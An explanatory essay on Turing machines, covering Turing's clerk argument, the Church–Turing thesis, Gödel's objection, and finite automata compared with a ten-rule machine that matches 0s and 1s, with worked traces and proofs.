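# Turing machines: how a finite table of rules with unlimited memory can compute anything computable, and whether finite hardware can reason

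## The parts of a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation. It has a short, fixed list of rules and an unlimited tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the model in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), and the American logician Alonzo Church named it after Turing in a review the following year. Computer scientists still use it to work out what computers can and cannot do in principle. Real devices run out of memory, and some people argue that laptops, brains and language models therefore fall short of a Turing machine and so cannot really reason. Whether this argument works depends on which part of the machine has to be unlimited, and in what sense.

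Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed in 1928. They wanted a mechanical procedure that takes any statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language for reasoning with words like "all", "some" and "not", and determines whether it can be derived by the rules of that logic. Writing down such a procedure would prove that one exists, but proving that none exists requires an exact definition of "procedure", because the proof has to cover every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, Turing intended his machines as this definition. He used it to prove that no procedure settles every case. Church had reached the same result slightly earlier by a different method.

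### Symbols, states, table, head and tape

A *symbol* is a mark from a finite set, for instance 0, 1 and the blank. The *tape* is a row of squares, each holding one symbol. The *head* is over one square at a time. It reads the symbol there, writes a symbol in its place (possibly the same one), and moves one square to the left or right. A *state* is one of the machine's finitely many internal conditions, which Turing called "m-configurations". The *transition table* is the machine's entire program, and it lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next for each combination of state and scanned symbol.

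A *configuration* consists of the machine's state, the contents of the tape and the position of the head at one moment. (Turing called this the "complete configuration" and used "configuration" for just the state and the scanned symbol.) The table determines each configuration from the previous one, so a computation is a chain of configurations.

A machine's state also serves as a small memory. The scanned symbol is the only one that can directly affect the next move, but Turing pointed out that by changing state a machine "can effectively remember" some of the symbols it has scanned before. The number of states is fixed, so this memory cannot grow. A machine with four states can distinguish at most four cases this way, and it must record on the tape anything else it will need later.

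In modern notation, Q stands for the set of states and Γ (capital gamma) for the set of tape symbols. Both sets are finite. The transition table then becomes a function, δ (delta), which the University of Calgary's *Introduction to Turing Machines* writes like this:

δ: Q × Γ → Q × Γ × {L, R}

The function δ takes a state and a symbol and returns a state, a symbol and a direction. For example, δ(q, 0) = (r, 1, L) means that when the machine is in state q and scans a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and goes into state r. With |Q| states and |Γ| symbols, the table has at most |Q| × |Γ| entries. The full definition adds a start state, an input alphabet (the symbols that may appear on the tape at the beginning) and two special states, *accept* and *reject*, in which the machine stops.

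Turing's 1936 machines had no such stopping states because he wanted each to print the digits of a real number, and most real numbers have infinitely many. He considered a machine defective if it stopped producing digits. The logician Emil Post wanted to solve problems that have an answer, so he needed machines that halt, and today's definitions are closer to his.

### Turing's first machine, step by step

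Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 without end, starting from a blank tape. It has four states, here b, c, e and f, and four rules:

- δ(b, blank) = (c, 0, R)
- δ(c, blank) = (e, blank, R)
- δ(e, blank) = (f, 1, R)
- δ(f, blank) = (b, blank, R)

Four states and three symbols make twelve pairs. The other eight never come up, because the head always moves right onto a blank square, so their rules don't matter. The first eight steps are shown below, with a dot for each blank square the head has passed.

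| Step | State | Square scanned | Written | Next state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 1 | 0 | c | 0 |
| 2 | c | 2 | blank | e | 0 · |
| 3 | e | 3 | 1 | f | 0 · 1 |
| 4 | f | 4 | blank | b | 0 · 1 · |
| 5 | b | 5 | 0 | c | 0 · 1 · 0 |
| 6 | c | 6 | blank | e | 0 · 1 · 0 · |
| 7 | e | 7 | 1 | f | 0 · 1 · 0 · 1 |
| 8 | f | 8 | blank | b | 0 · 1 · 0 · 1 · |

After step 4 the machine is back in state b over a blank square, with only blanks ahead of it, as it was at the start. The same thing happens every four steps from then on, so four rules can produce an endless sequence of digits. Turing left the gaps between digits deliberately, because he liked to keep every second square free for rough notes that the machine could erase, while the digits stayed in place.

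This machine makes almost no use of its tape as memory. The head never goes back to read anything, and the state alone determines which digit comes next. Turing also gave a single-state version that prints the same sequence, for which he allowed the head to move twice within one rule. On a blank square it prints 0; on a 0 it moves two squares right and prints 1; on a 1 it moves two squares right and prints 0. Because it has only one state, this machine can't use its state to record which digit it printed last, so it reads that digit from the tape.

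### An unlimited tape is not an infinite one

Because the digits never stop, the tape must never run out, but descriptions of Turing machines differ in their wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry describes the tape as "infinite". The earlier version, De Mol (2018), *Turing Machines*, has "potentially infinite", as does the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing machines* (1998). This is an old distinction in the philosophy of mathematics. An actual infinity exists as a complete object, like the set of all whole numbers. A potential infinity is a process that can always go one step further but has only ever gone finitely far, like counting. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online work on cybernetics and philosophy, illustrates the difference with a machine that generates the whole numbers one after another. The process has no end, but the machine is finite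 and could be built out of metal with an electric motor.

A Turing machine's tape needs to be only potentially infinite, meaning that it can be finite at every moment as long as it can always be extended. Lederer (2026) explains in *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny* that the input is finite and each step fills at most one blank square. So after t steps on an input of n symbols, at most n + t squares are non-blank. The tape could start out as long as the input, with more blank tape added whenever the head reaches the end, as people calculating on paper take a fresh sheet when they run out. Since the head moves only one square per step, the computation is the same, square for square, as on an endless tape.

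To let one machine work on a description of another, the basis of his universal machine, Turing encoded configurations as strings of letters. He warned that giving every blank on the tape its own code would leave the configuration with no finite description, so he wrote down only the stretch of tape in use. Fourteen years later, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) wrote that a computer with an unlimited store can have only a finite part of it in use at any one time, and that only a finite amount can exist, but "we can imagine more and more being added as required".

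The tape is still an idealisation, because the definition sets no limit on its length and any real memory has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some functions a Turing machine can compute may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The definition leaves out the limit so that a function doesn't fail to count as computable merely because somebody ran out of paper.

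### Finite automata, space and "computable"

A Turing machine that cannot write is much weaker, no more powerful than a *finite automaton*, which has states and a transition table but no memory that can grow. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right, updates its state at each symbol, and accepts or rejects the input according to its final state.

Lecture slides from Florida State University describe a four-state automaton that reads strings of a's and b's. From the start state q1, an a leads to q2, and further a's leave the automaton there. The first b after that leads to q3, the only accepting state, and further b's leave it in q3. Anything out of order leads to q4, which it never leaves. The automaton therefore accepts strings of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, such as ab and aaabb, and rejects others, such as ba and aba. A set of strings that some finite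 automaton can recognise, like this one, is a *regular language*.

Four states are enough here even for a string of a million symbols, because the machine only has to track which of four situations applies to the part it has already read. Bun's lecture slides *Turing Machines* (2021) list simple pattern matching and checking parity (whether a count is odd or even) among the things finite automata can do, and unbounded counting among the things they cannot. Slides from UC Davis attribute such limits to a lack of access to arbitrary amounts of memory. An automaton that could move its head back and forth over the input any number of times, but could never write, would still recognise only the regular languages.

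The *space* of a computation is the number of tape squares it uses, as a function of the length of the input. St. Francis Xavier University's *Turing Machines* (2026) treats space as the abstract counterpart of a computer's memory, and the number of steps as the counterpart of time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a machine that adds two numbers. Each number n is written as a row of n + 1 ones, with a single 0 between the two rows, so 3 + 4 takes up 4 + 1 + 5 = 10 squares. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases another 1. This leaves a row of eight ones, which stands for 7. The same procedure needs 7,003 squares for 3,000 + 4,000.

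The adder uses only the squares that held its input, but other machines use more. Lederer describes one that checks whether the parentheses in a string match. It writes an extra mark beyond the end of the input for every parenthesis still open, so a row of n opening parentheses takes 2n squares.

A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, given any input on which the function has a value, halts with that value on its tape. The machine may take any finite number of steps and use any finite amount of tape. Turing originally defined computability for numbers. A number is computable if a machine can write out its decimal expansion digit by digit, as one can for π. His argument that these few parts are enough to compute anything a person could work out by following rules rests on comparing the machine to a clerk calculating on squared paper.

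A class of machines, or a system such as a programming language, is *Turing-complete* if it can compute every function that Turing machines can. Machines with several tapes, machines with a two-dimensional sheet in place of a tape, and machines with only two symbols all compute exactly the same functions as the standard kind, so these classes are Turing-complete too. The class of finite automata is not. The adder is a Turing machine, but it is not Turing-complete because its table only adds.

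### What is fixed before the input arrives

The adder's table has four states and two symbols, so it has eight entries, two of which are never used. The same entries work for 3 + 4, for 3,000 + 4,000 and for sums that nobody has ever written down. A machine could add without a growing memory by storing all the answers in advance, but then its table would have to grow instead. A list of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and doesn't include 1,000 + 1. Any longer list would also fail once the numbers were large enough.

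A table of rules is complete before the input arrives, so its writer is committed to how it behaves on inputs of every length, and it is impossible to test them all. Lederer, a retired computer science lecturer, had tested his parentheses machine on every string up to a certain length and come to believe that it worked. To be sure, he had to prove it for all lengths at once, with the help of a program that checks proofs. The proof is possible because the machine has the same six working states and five tape symbols however long the string is.

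The sizes of Q, Γ and δ are fixed in advance, but the amount of tape a Turing machine uses depends on the input and need not be known beforehand. Every Turing machine has a finite set of rules, so having finite rules does not by itself make a laptop, a brain or a language model weaker than a Turing machine. To compare each of them with a Turing machine, we must establish what is fixed and where, if anywhere, it keeps memory that can grow.

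## A human clerk calculating on squared paper

When Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who calculated by rote. Businesses, governments and research institutions employed many thousands of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). In section 9 of the paper, Turing argued that a machine with a finite table and a tape can do any calculation such a clerk can do.

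Turing needed this step to settle the Entscheidungsproblem. He could prove that no Turing machine solves it, but that alone didn't rule out a person solving it with pencil and paper by following rules that no Turing machine can copy. He admitted that any argument on this point has to appeal to intuition, which made it "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He based his own argument on a few limits on what a clerk can see, remember and reach.

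### The clerk's limits

Turing supposed that the clerk writes symbols on paper divided into squares "like a child's arithmetic book". A child adding 27 and 15 uses both dimensions of the page, writing one number under the other so that the 7 is directly above the 5. Turing considered the second dimension a convenience and assumed that the clerk works on a single strip. On a strip the sum might read 27+15, with the 7 and the 5 three squares apart. The clerk has to go back and forth more but needs no new abilities.

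Turing spent only a few lines on the step from two-dimensional paper to a one-dimensional strip. His student Robin Gandy objected that it is "not totally obvious" that a calculation in two or three dimensions can move to a strip with every step still local. If two hundred-digit numbers are written on a strip with one square between them, their last digits are 101 squares apart, too far for the clerk to see both at a glance. But the clerk can cover that distance in short moves, and a machine with a two-dimensional sheet computes nothing that a machine with a tape cannot. The logician Wilfried Sieg's *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (2020) also faults Turing for dismissing the second dimension without argument. It adds that one can rigorously prove that a Turing machine can do any calculation a clerk can do on a strip, and extend the proof to very general arrangements of symbols.

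Next, Turing assumed that the clerk uses only finitely many symbols, because in an infinite set some would be too alike to tell apart. He made this precise in a footnote by treating a symbol as a patch of ink inside a square and measuring the difference between two symbols by the work needed to move the ink of one into the shape of the other. By this measure, any infinite set of symbols contains pairs that are arbitrarily close. The restriction matters little, because the clerk can write a string of symbols where one won't do, as we do with numerals and words.

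A string is harder to take in than a single symbol, however. Turing pointed out that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. (The first has sixteen nines and the second fifteen.) He therefore assumed a bound B on the number of squares the clerk can see at one moment. To see more, the clerk has to look again.

He also supposed that the clerk's attention moves at most L squares at a time, for some fixed L. He expected the objection that people can immediately find even a distant square if a special mark makes it stand out. If each mark is a single symbol, there can be only finitely many marked squares, so Turing added them to the squares the clerk can see. Recognising a mark made of several symbols can take several steps. Readers of a mathematical paper can recognise a theorem by its number at a glance if the numbers stay below 1,000 or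 so. But if a very long paper cited Theorem 157767733443477, a reader would have to compare the fifteen digits one at a time to be sure of finding the right theorem, perhaps ticking them off in pencil to avoid counting any twice.

So recognising a long number takes many small steps, and the ticks are notes on paper. Turing had already written rules for a machine that does the same thing. It marks the two strings, compares the first marked symbol of each, erases those two marks if the symbols agree, and repeats until no marks are left. The machine needs the same number of states for fifteen digits as for fifteen million.

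The last limit is on the number of the clerk's states of mind. Turing held that the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind" together determine what the clerk does next, including the next state of mind. He supposed that only finitely many states of mind need to be considered because, as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them.

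### From the clerk to the machine

Turing broke the clerk's work into operations too simple to divide further. In each, the clerk changes at most one symbol, on a square in view, or shifts attention by at most a fixed number of squares, and may also change state of mind. Turing then described a machine with the same limits and remarked that it does not differ essentially from the machines he had defined earlier.

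| The clerk | A machine with the clerk's limits | A standard Turing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Writes on squared paper, treated as one strip | Has a tape | Has a tape |
| Can tell finitely many symbols apart | Uses finitely many symbols | Has a finite set Γ |
| Sees at most B squares at once | Scans B squares | Scans one square |
| Shifts attention by at most L squares | Shifts a scanned square by at most L | Moves the head one square |
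| Has finitely many states of mind | Has one state for each of them | Has a finite set Q, usually larger |
| Acts on the symbols in view and the state of mind | Follows a finite table | Follows δ |

Getting from the middle column to the right-hand one takes extra states. Suppose a clerk has 50 states of mind, uses ten symbols and sees three adjacent squares at once. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 things the clerk might see, and so 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 possible situations. A standard machine can step across the three squares and use its state to keep track of what it has read. It needs somewhat more than 50,000 states for this, and others to make the change and then count off up to L single moves, so its table is enormous but finite. If the squares in view were far apart, the machine could mark them on the tape and move between the marks.

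The construction works only because each of these quantities has a limit. If the clerk could see any number of squares at once, no finite table could list every situation. The limits on the clerk's eyesight, reach, symbols and states of mind are the same for every problem, and everything that depends on the size of the problem goes on the paper.

### Writing more, remembering less

Turing argued that a clerk doing a harder calculation can write more symbols on the tape instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

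A clerk who multiplies 47 by 86 mentally has to remember 47 × 6 = 282 while working out 47 × 80 = 3,760, and needs a different state of mind for each value that first product might have had. A clerk who writes 282 down can then forget it. While writing it, the clerk has to remember only the carry from one digit to the next, which is never more than 8, however long the numbers are. Multiplying twenty-digit numbers mentally would require an enormous number of states of mind, but the written method just needs more paper. In 1956 Claude Shannon proved that a Turing machine needs only two states if it has enough different symbols.

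Turing gave a second version of the argument that leaves out human states of mind, which some readers may still worry are richer than any setting of levers and wheels. A clerk can always stop, forget everything and resume later if he has left a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined a clerk who does only one step at a sitting, so each note has to tell him how to carry out the next step and how to write the next note. The note, which anyone can read, replaces the state of mind. Together, the tape and the current note contain everything about the progress of the calculation.

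The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies similarly that, whatever a state of mind is like, its effect on the calculation can be written as a list with one line for each thing the clerk might see. For the clerk with 50 states of mind, there would be 50 lists of 1,000 lines each. One could write them all on the tape in advance, and the machine could look up each step there. This reply assumes that the number of states of mind is finite, which Gödel later disputed.

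### The Church–Turing thesis

Logicians call a method *effective* if it consists of finitely many exact instructions and, when followed without mistakes, produces the result in finitely many steps. A person must also be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper and without any insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an effective method, unlike "think of a clever proof".

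The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person can obtain by an effective method. The converse is easy to show, because a transition table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with enough paper and patience can follow.

The thesis is not a theorem because "Turing machine" has a mathematical definition but "effective method" is an informal idea that depends on words like "insight". Church had proposed his own version as a definition. Emil Post criticised him for this because he considered it a working hypothesis, and thought that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Someone could refute the thesis by producing a plainly effective method for a function that no Turing machine computes, but nobody has.

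Several logicians have tried to prove the thesis from axioms. Sieg stated Turing's limits on the clerk as axioms and proved that a Turing machine can reproduce any system that satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a proof convinces only people who accept that the axioms capture what an effective method is, and that this is another unproved claim of the same kind. Still, a few precise axioms are easier to examine than the whole idea of a procedure.

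Turing gave two further kinds of evidence in 1936. First, he proved that his machines can compute many of the numbers that mathematicians care about, such as e and all real algebraic numbers (real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients). He stated that a machine can compute the limit of a series if it can compute both the terms and how many of them guarantee a given accuracy, and he applied this to π using the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). Second, he outlined a proof in an appendix that his definition agrees with Church's very different one.

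Church's definition uses the *lambda calculus*, which has no tape, head or states. It represents functions as formulas and computes with them by substitution. Numbers are formulas too. The number 2 is λyx.y(yx), which means "apply y to x, then apply y to the result", and 3 applies y three times. The formula λabc.b(abc) adds one, because it applies b once more than the number a does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Turing machines shows that applying this formula to 2 gives, after a few substitutions, λbc.b(b(bc)), which is 3 with different letters.

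Turing proved in two steps that his machines and the lambda calculus can compute the same things. He first described a machine that produces, one by one, every formula reachable from a given formula by substitution, and checks whether each one stands for the next digit of the answer. He then encoded every configuration of a machine as a number, which turns the machine's table into a function from the number of one configuration to the number of the next. The lambda calculus can express this function and apply it n times, which gives the machine's configuration after n steps.

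Post independently arrived at almost the same model as Turing, also in 1936. He described a worker in an endless row of boxes, who can mark a box, unmark it, move one box to the left or right, and check whether the present box is marked. The worker follows a finite list of numbered directions, each of which includes the number of the next direction or an order to stop. The equivalence of the two models, which Post did not prove, followed from Shannon's later proof that any Turing machine has an equivalent with only two symbols.

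Several logicians have warned against treating the agreement between these definitions as proof. Equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong, and Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error common to all of them. A similar mistake had nearly happened before. In the 1920s the *primitive recursive functions*, a large class built up by simple rules of repetition, might have seemed to include everything a person could calculate. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside the class whose values anyone can calculate by rule. Turing's analysis of the clerk carries more weight than the agreement between the definitions because it starts from what a person calculating can do, rather than from a formalism as the others do.

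Kurt Gödel, known for his incompleteness theorems of 1931, called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after he had seen Turing's version.

### Gödel's objection

In 1972, Gödel published a note accusing Turing of a "philosophical error". *Intuition and Ingenuity* (Chen, 2022) quotes most of it. Gödel took Turing to be arguing that the mind cannot do anything a machine cannot. He wrote that Turing had ignored that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". In Gödel's view, people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep acquiring new ones. A mind may have only finitely many distinguishable states at each stage, but the number may grow towards infinity as the work goes on.

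Gödel's example was set theory, where mathematicians can add "axioms of infinity", which assert that ever larger infinite sets exist. These new axioms can settle questions that the old ones leave open. If there were a systematic way to keep finding them, people might be able to carry out a procedure that no machine can. Gödel conceded that nobody understood the process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

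Sieg replies that Gödel mistook Turing's aim. Turing was describing people who carry out mechanical procedures, and someone doing that is not supposed to develop new concepts. A clerk who came to understand multiplication more deeply in the middle of a sum, and changed the method as a result, would no longer be following the rules. Turing didn't think all of mathematics was mechanical in this way. He noted in the 1936 paper that people might be able to calculate any given number of digits of a certain uncomputable sequence, though "not by a uniform process", because they would need a new method from time to time. In 1948 he wrote that intelligence takes "initiative" as well as "discipline", and that the task was to find out what initiative is and copy it in machines.

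Gödel's argument also has a gap, even if we take it to be about the mind in general. A mind whose number of states keeps growing can't necessarily do more than a Turing machine, because the machine's memory can grow too. The logician Hao Wang argued that the answer depends on how the mind develops. If a computable rule leads from each stage to the next, a single machine could go through the same stages and do whatever the mind does at each. Gödel's argument therefore works only if the mind develops in a way no machine could reproduce.

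Stephen Kleene, who had worked with Church on the lambda calculus, was blunter and called Gödel's idea "pie in the sky". For Kleene, one person must be able to explain an algorithm completely to another before the calculation starts, which rules out any method that depends on concepts nobody has thought of yet. Chen thinks that this misses the point, since Gödel was asking whether there might be finite procedures that are not mechanical, and never denied that Turing had defined algorithms correctly.

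In Chen's reading, Turing and Gödel disagreed mainly about whether writing more can replace any complicated state of mind that a calculation needs. Turing held that it can. Gödel doubted this for states of mind that consist in understanding what an abstract concept means. If he was right, mathematicians can do things that no amount of note-taking can replace. The thesis about clerks would still be true, because an effective method by definition requires no such understanding. Gödel did not, however, have an example of the kind of procedure he had in mind.

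### Clerks and physical devices

Turing's limits come from human eyesight and memory, so they don't automatically apply to machines. A clerk changes one symbol at a time, for instance, while a machine might change a million parts at once. *An abstract model for parallel computations*, an analysis of Gandy's work, says that Turing traced his limits to the clerk's memory, while Gandy based his on physics.

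In 1980, Gandy considered devices that work in separate steps, with each state determining the next, and laid down four principles that such devices should obey. He proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that obeys them, however many of its parts operate at the same time. An ordinary digital computer is this kind of device, so its many parts make it faster but do not let it compute any function that a Turing machine cannot.

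Copeland and Shagrir argue in *Physical computation* that Gandy's principles don't cover every possible machine. They discuss idealised devices, some set in Newton's physics and some in Einstein's, that fall outside the principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another. If there were paths through spacetime that loop back into their own past, a device that used them could solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine for any Turing machine whether it will ever stop. No Turing machine can do that. Nobody has built such a device, and a clerk with pencil and paper could not do its work by following rules. Building one would refute the claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any physical system can, which is a different thesis from Turing's.

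## A ten-rule table that does what no finite automaton can

Turing's clerk handles a bigger problem by using more paper, with the same rules and the same number of states of mind. A very small machine shows what the paper adds. It accepts strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 and 000111, and rejects everything else, such as 001, 011 and 0101. Ten rules are enough to do this for strings of any length, but no finite automaton can recognize exactly these strings, however many states it has.

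The machine compares the number of 0s and 1s without counting them. It crosses off the first 0 by writing X over it, goes right and crosses off the first 1 by writing Y over it, then comes back and repeats with the next pair. If the 0s and the 1s run out together, there were equally many.

### The ten rules

Lecture slides from the University of Iowa give the table below. Each filled cell has the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A dash means there is no rule, so the machine stops and rejects.

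| State | 0 | 1 | X | Y | blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | X, R, q1 | – | – | Y, R, q3 | – |
| q1 | 0, R, q1 | Y, L, q2 | – | Y, R, q1 | – |
| q2 | 0, L, q2 | – | X, R, q0 | Y, L, q2 | – |
| q3 | – | – | – | Y, R, q3 | accept |

In state q0 the machine crosses off a 0. In q1 it moves right, past any 0s and Ys, to the next 1 and crosses it off. In q2 it moves left to the nearest X, then steps one square to the right, where the next 0 should be. If it finds a Y there instead, no 0s are left, so it enters q3 and moves right to the end of the string to check that no 1s are left.

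On 0011 the machine accepts at step 13:

| Step | State | Square scanned | Read | Written | Next state | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q0 | 1 | 0 | X | q1 | X011 |
| 2 | q1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | q1 | X011 |
| 3 | q1 | 3 | 1 | Y | q2 | X0Y1 |
| 4 | q2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | q2 | X0Y1 |
| 5 | q2 | 1 | X | X | q0 | X0Y1 |
| 6 | q0 | 2 | 0 | X | q1 | XXY1 |
| 7 | q1 | 3 | Y | Y | q1 | XXY1 |
| 8 | q1 | 4 | 1 | Y | q2 | XXYY |
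| 9 | q2 | 3 | Y | Y | q2 | XXYY |
| 10 | q2 | 2 | X | X | q0 | XXYY |
| 11 | q0 | 3 | Y | Y | q3 | XXYY |
| 12 | q3 | 4 | Y | Y | q3 | XXYY |
| 13 | q3 | 5 | blank | – | accept | XXYY |

On 001 the machine takes the same first seven steps. It has then crossed off both 0s and is in state q1, looking for a second 1, but square 4 is blank. It has no rule for q1 and a blank, so it rejects.

Ten of the table's twenty cells have no rule. The machine never reaches five of these, and each of the other five catches a different fault: an unmatched 0 (q1 on a blank); a leftover 1, as in 011 (q3 on a 1); a 0 after a 1, as in 0101 (q3 on a 0); a 1 at the start (q0 on a 1); and an empty string (q0 on a blank).

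The pattern on the tape proves that the table works for strings of any length, not just the short ones traced. Suppose the string has n 0s followed by m 1s. After r rounds of crossing off, the tape holds r Xs, n − r 0s, r Ys and m − r 1s, in that order. Each further round increases r by 1 and keeps the pattern, so the machine finishes with no 0s or 1s left over only if n = m.

*Formal Languages and Their Relation to Automata* (Hopcroft and Ullman, 1969) uses a version with six states and eleven rules. It checks for remaining 0s while the head is still moving left, which needs an extra state. Both versions take 25 steps to accept 000111.

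### The pigeonhole proof

Once a finite automaton has read the 0s, only its state can still depend on how many there were. Suppose an automaton with k states did the task correctly, and we run it on k + 1 strings: one 0, two 0s, and so on up to k + 1 0s. There are more strings than states, so by the *pigeonhole principle* at least two of the strings must leave the automaton in the same state. Let i and j be the numbers of 0s in these two strings, where i ≠ j.

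Now let the automaton read i 1s after the i 0s and, separately, after the j 0s. It is in the same state before the 1s both times, so it ends in the same state. But it should accept i 0s followed by i 1s and reject j 0s followed by i 1s. A state either accepts or rejects, so the automaton gets one of the two strings wrong.

The four-state automaton for a's followed by b's makes this mistake on a string as short as aab. It is in the same state after a, aa and aaa, so it accepts both ab and aab. With enough states, an automaton can handle all strings correctly up to any chosen length, but the proof works for every k, so there is always a longer string that it gets wrong. The University of Illinois' *Proving Nonregularity* applies the argument to all numbers of 0s at once. Every two of them need different states, so the automaton would need infinitely many.

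Going back over the 0s without writing on them would not help, as Rabin and Scott proved in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, the 1959 paper that set out much of the theory. A trip back into the 0s can only bring the head out in some state, which depends on the state in which it went in. A list with one entry for each of the k states therefore describes everything the 0s can contribute. There are finitely many such lists, so an ordinary automaton with more states can keep track of the right one as it reads.

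### The remainder on division by 7

Length alone does not make an input hard for a finite automaton. An automaton can find the remainder of a number on division by 7 even if the number has a million digits. It does long division but keeps only the remainder. If the digits read so far leave remainder r, and the next digit is d, the new remainder is the remainder of 10r + d on division by 7. For 365, the first digit gives 3. Then 10 × 3 + 6 = 36 leaves 1, and 10 × 1 + 5 = 15 leaves 1. This is correct, since 365 = 52 × 7 + 1.

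There are only seven possible remainders, so seven states are enough. Alexeev, in *Minimal DFAs for Testing Divisibility*, describes the same construction for any divisor and any base. In binary, a 0 takes the automaton from remainder r to the remainder of 2r, and a 1 takes it to that of 2r + 1, so the whole table has fourteen entries:

| Remainder so far | Next digit 0 | Next digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
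| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |

The number 100 is 1100100 in binary. Starting from 0, the automaton passes through 1, 3, 6, 5, 4, 1 and 2, and 2 is the remainder when 100 is divided by 7. Alexeev also proved that an automaton needs at least seven states to test divisibility by 7 in any base that shares no factor with 7, including binary and decimal. The idea is much older than automata. *M. Pascal's division machine* (Sakarovitch, 2009) quotes a treatise in which Blaise Pascal promised a method of telling from a number's digits, in any base, whether any other number divides it.

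This automaton also fails to distinguish some numbers. It is in the same state after 365 as after 1, because both leave remainder 1. This causes no errors, because adding the same digits to the end of both numbers always gives equal remainders. For example, 3652 and 12 both leave 5. With 0s and 1s, an automaton that is in the same state after two different numbers of 0s will make an error, because some continuation should lead to a different answer for each.

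*Limitations of Finite Automata* (Poremba and Bun, 2026) gives a general test. Two strings are *distinguishable* if adding the same continuation to both can make one acceptable and the other not. An automaton needs a separate state for each string in any set whose members are all distinguishable from one another. Conversely, if no such set has more than k members, some automaton with k states can do the task. This result is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It implies, as the two examples suggest, that a finite automaton can do a task exactly when only a fixed number of distinctions among earlier inputs can matter later, however long the input is.

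Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, gives finding the remainder after division by 7 as an example of what finite automata can do, and checking whether parentheses are balanced as an example of what they can't. Checking balance in a row of opening parentheses followed by a row of closing ones is our task with different symbols.

### What the marks add

The pigeonhole proof fails for the ten-rule machine because its next moves depend on the tape as well as on its state. The machine can be in state q2, scanning a 0, after five rounds or five hundred, and only the Xs and Ys on the tape show how many have passed. These marks also let the machine find its place, since the rule for q2 is to move left until it reaches an X, however far away it is. Without the marks, the machine would have to track that distance with its four states, which can't record arbitrarily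 large distances.

The same ten rules work for 4 symbols and for 4 million. The machine uses one square for each input symbol and one for the blank at the end, so 0011 takes 5 squares, and two million 0s followed by two million 1s take 4,000,001. Its memory grows with the input because it can write on every square the input occupies.

A machine with a separate tape for its notes could manage with much less space, because it could count the 0s in binary, and two million has only 21 binary digits. But the space it needs must still grow with the input. *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition* (Pighizzini, 2015) surveys results on machines that have a separate work tape and read their input once from left to right. If such a machine never uses more than some fixed number of squares on its work tape, a finite automaton can do the same job. Otherwise, its work space must grow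 at least in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length.

Akhlaghpour requires growth of this kind in any system that is to compute everything a Turing machine can. The system's description must not limit how much memory it uses, so the system must be able to take up more after it has received its input. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the ten-rule machine meets it and can still perform only one task.

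Rabin and Scott saw the same feature as a defect. They thought the Turing machine was an unrealistic model of actual computers because nobody can say in advance how much tape it will need, and that finite automata were a better approximation. For the ten-rule machine, the amount is easy to work out from the length of the input, but no fixed amount is enough for every input.

### The price in steps

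The machine pays for its small table by walking. With n 0s and n 1s, crossing off one pair and returning takes 2n + 1 steps. There are n pairs, and the final check takes n + 1 steps, so the total is

n(2n + 1) + (n + 1) = 2n² + 2n + 1.

| Length of the string | Steps to accept |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 25 |
| 40 | 841 |
| 4,000 | 8,004,001 |
| 4,000,000 | 8,000,004,000,001 |

Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps. At a billion steps per second, the last string would take over two hours.

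A faster table, described in slides from UMass, crosses off every other 0 and every other 1 on each round and rejects if the total number of symbols left is ever odd. Slides from MIT explain that this compares the two counts in binary, one digit at a time. A number's last binary digit shows whether it is odd or even, and halving the number (rounding down) removes that digit. With five 0s and seven 1s (101 and 111 in binary), both counts are odd, so the first round finds no difference. That leaves two 0s and three 1s. One count is even and the other odd, so the total is odd and the machine rejects. Two million 0s and two million 1s need about 21 rounds of a few sweeps each, or a few hundred million steps instead of eight trillion.

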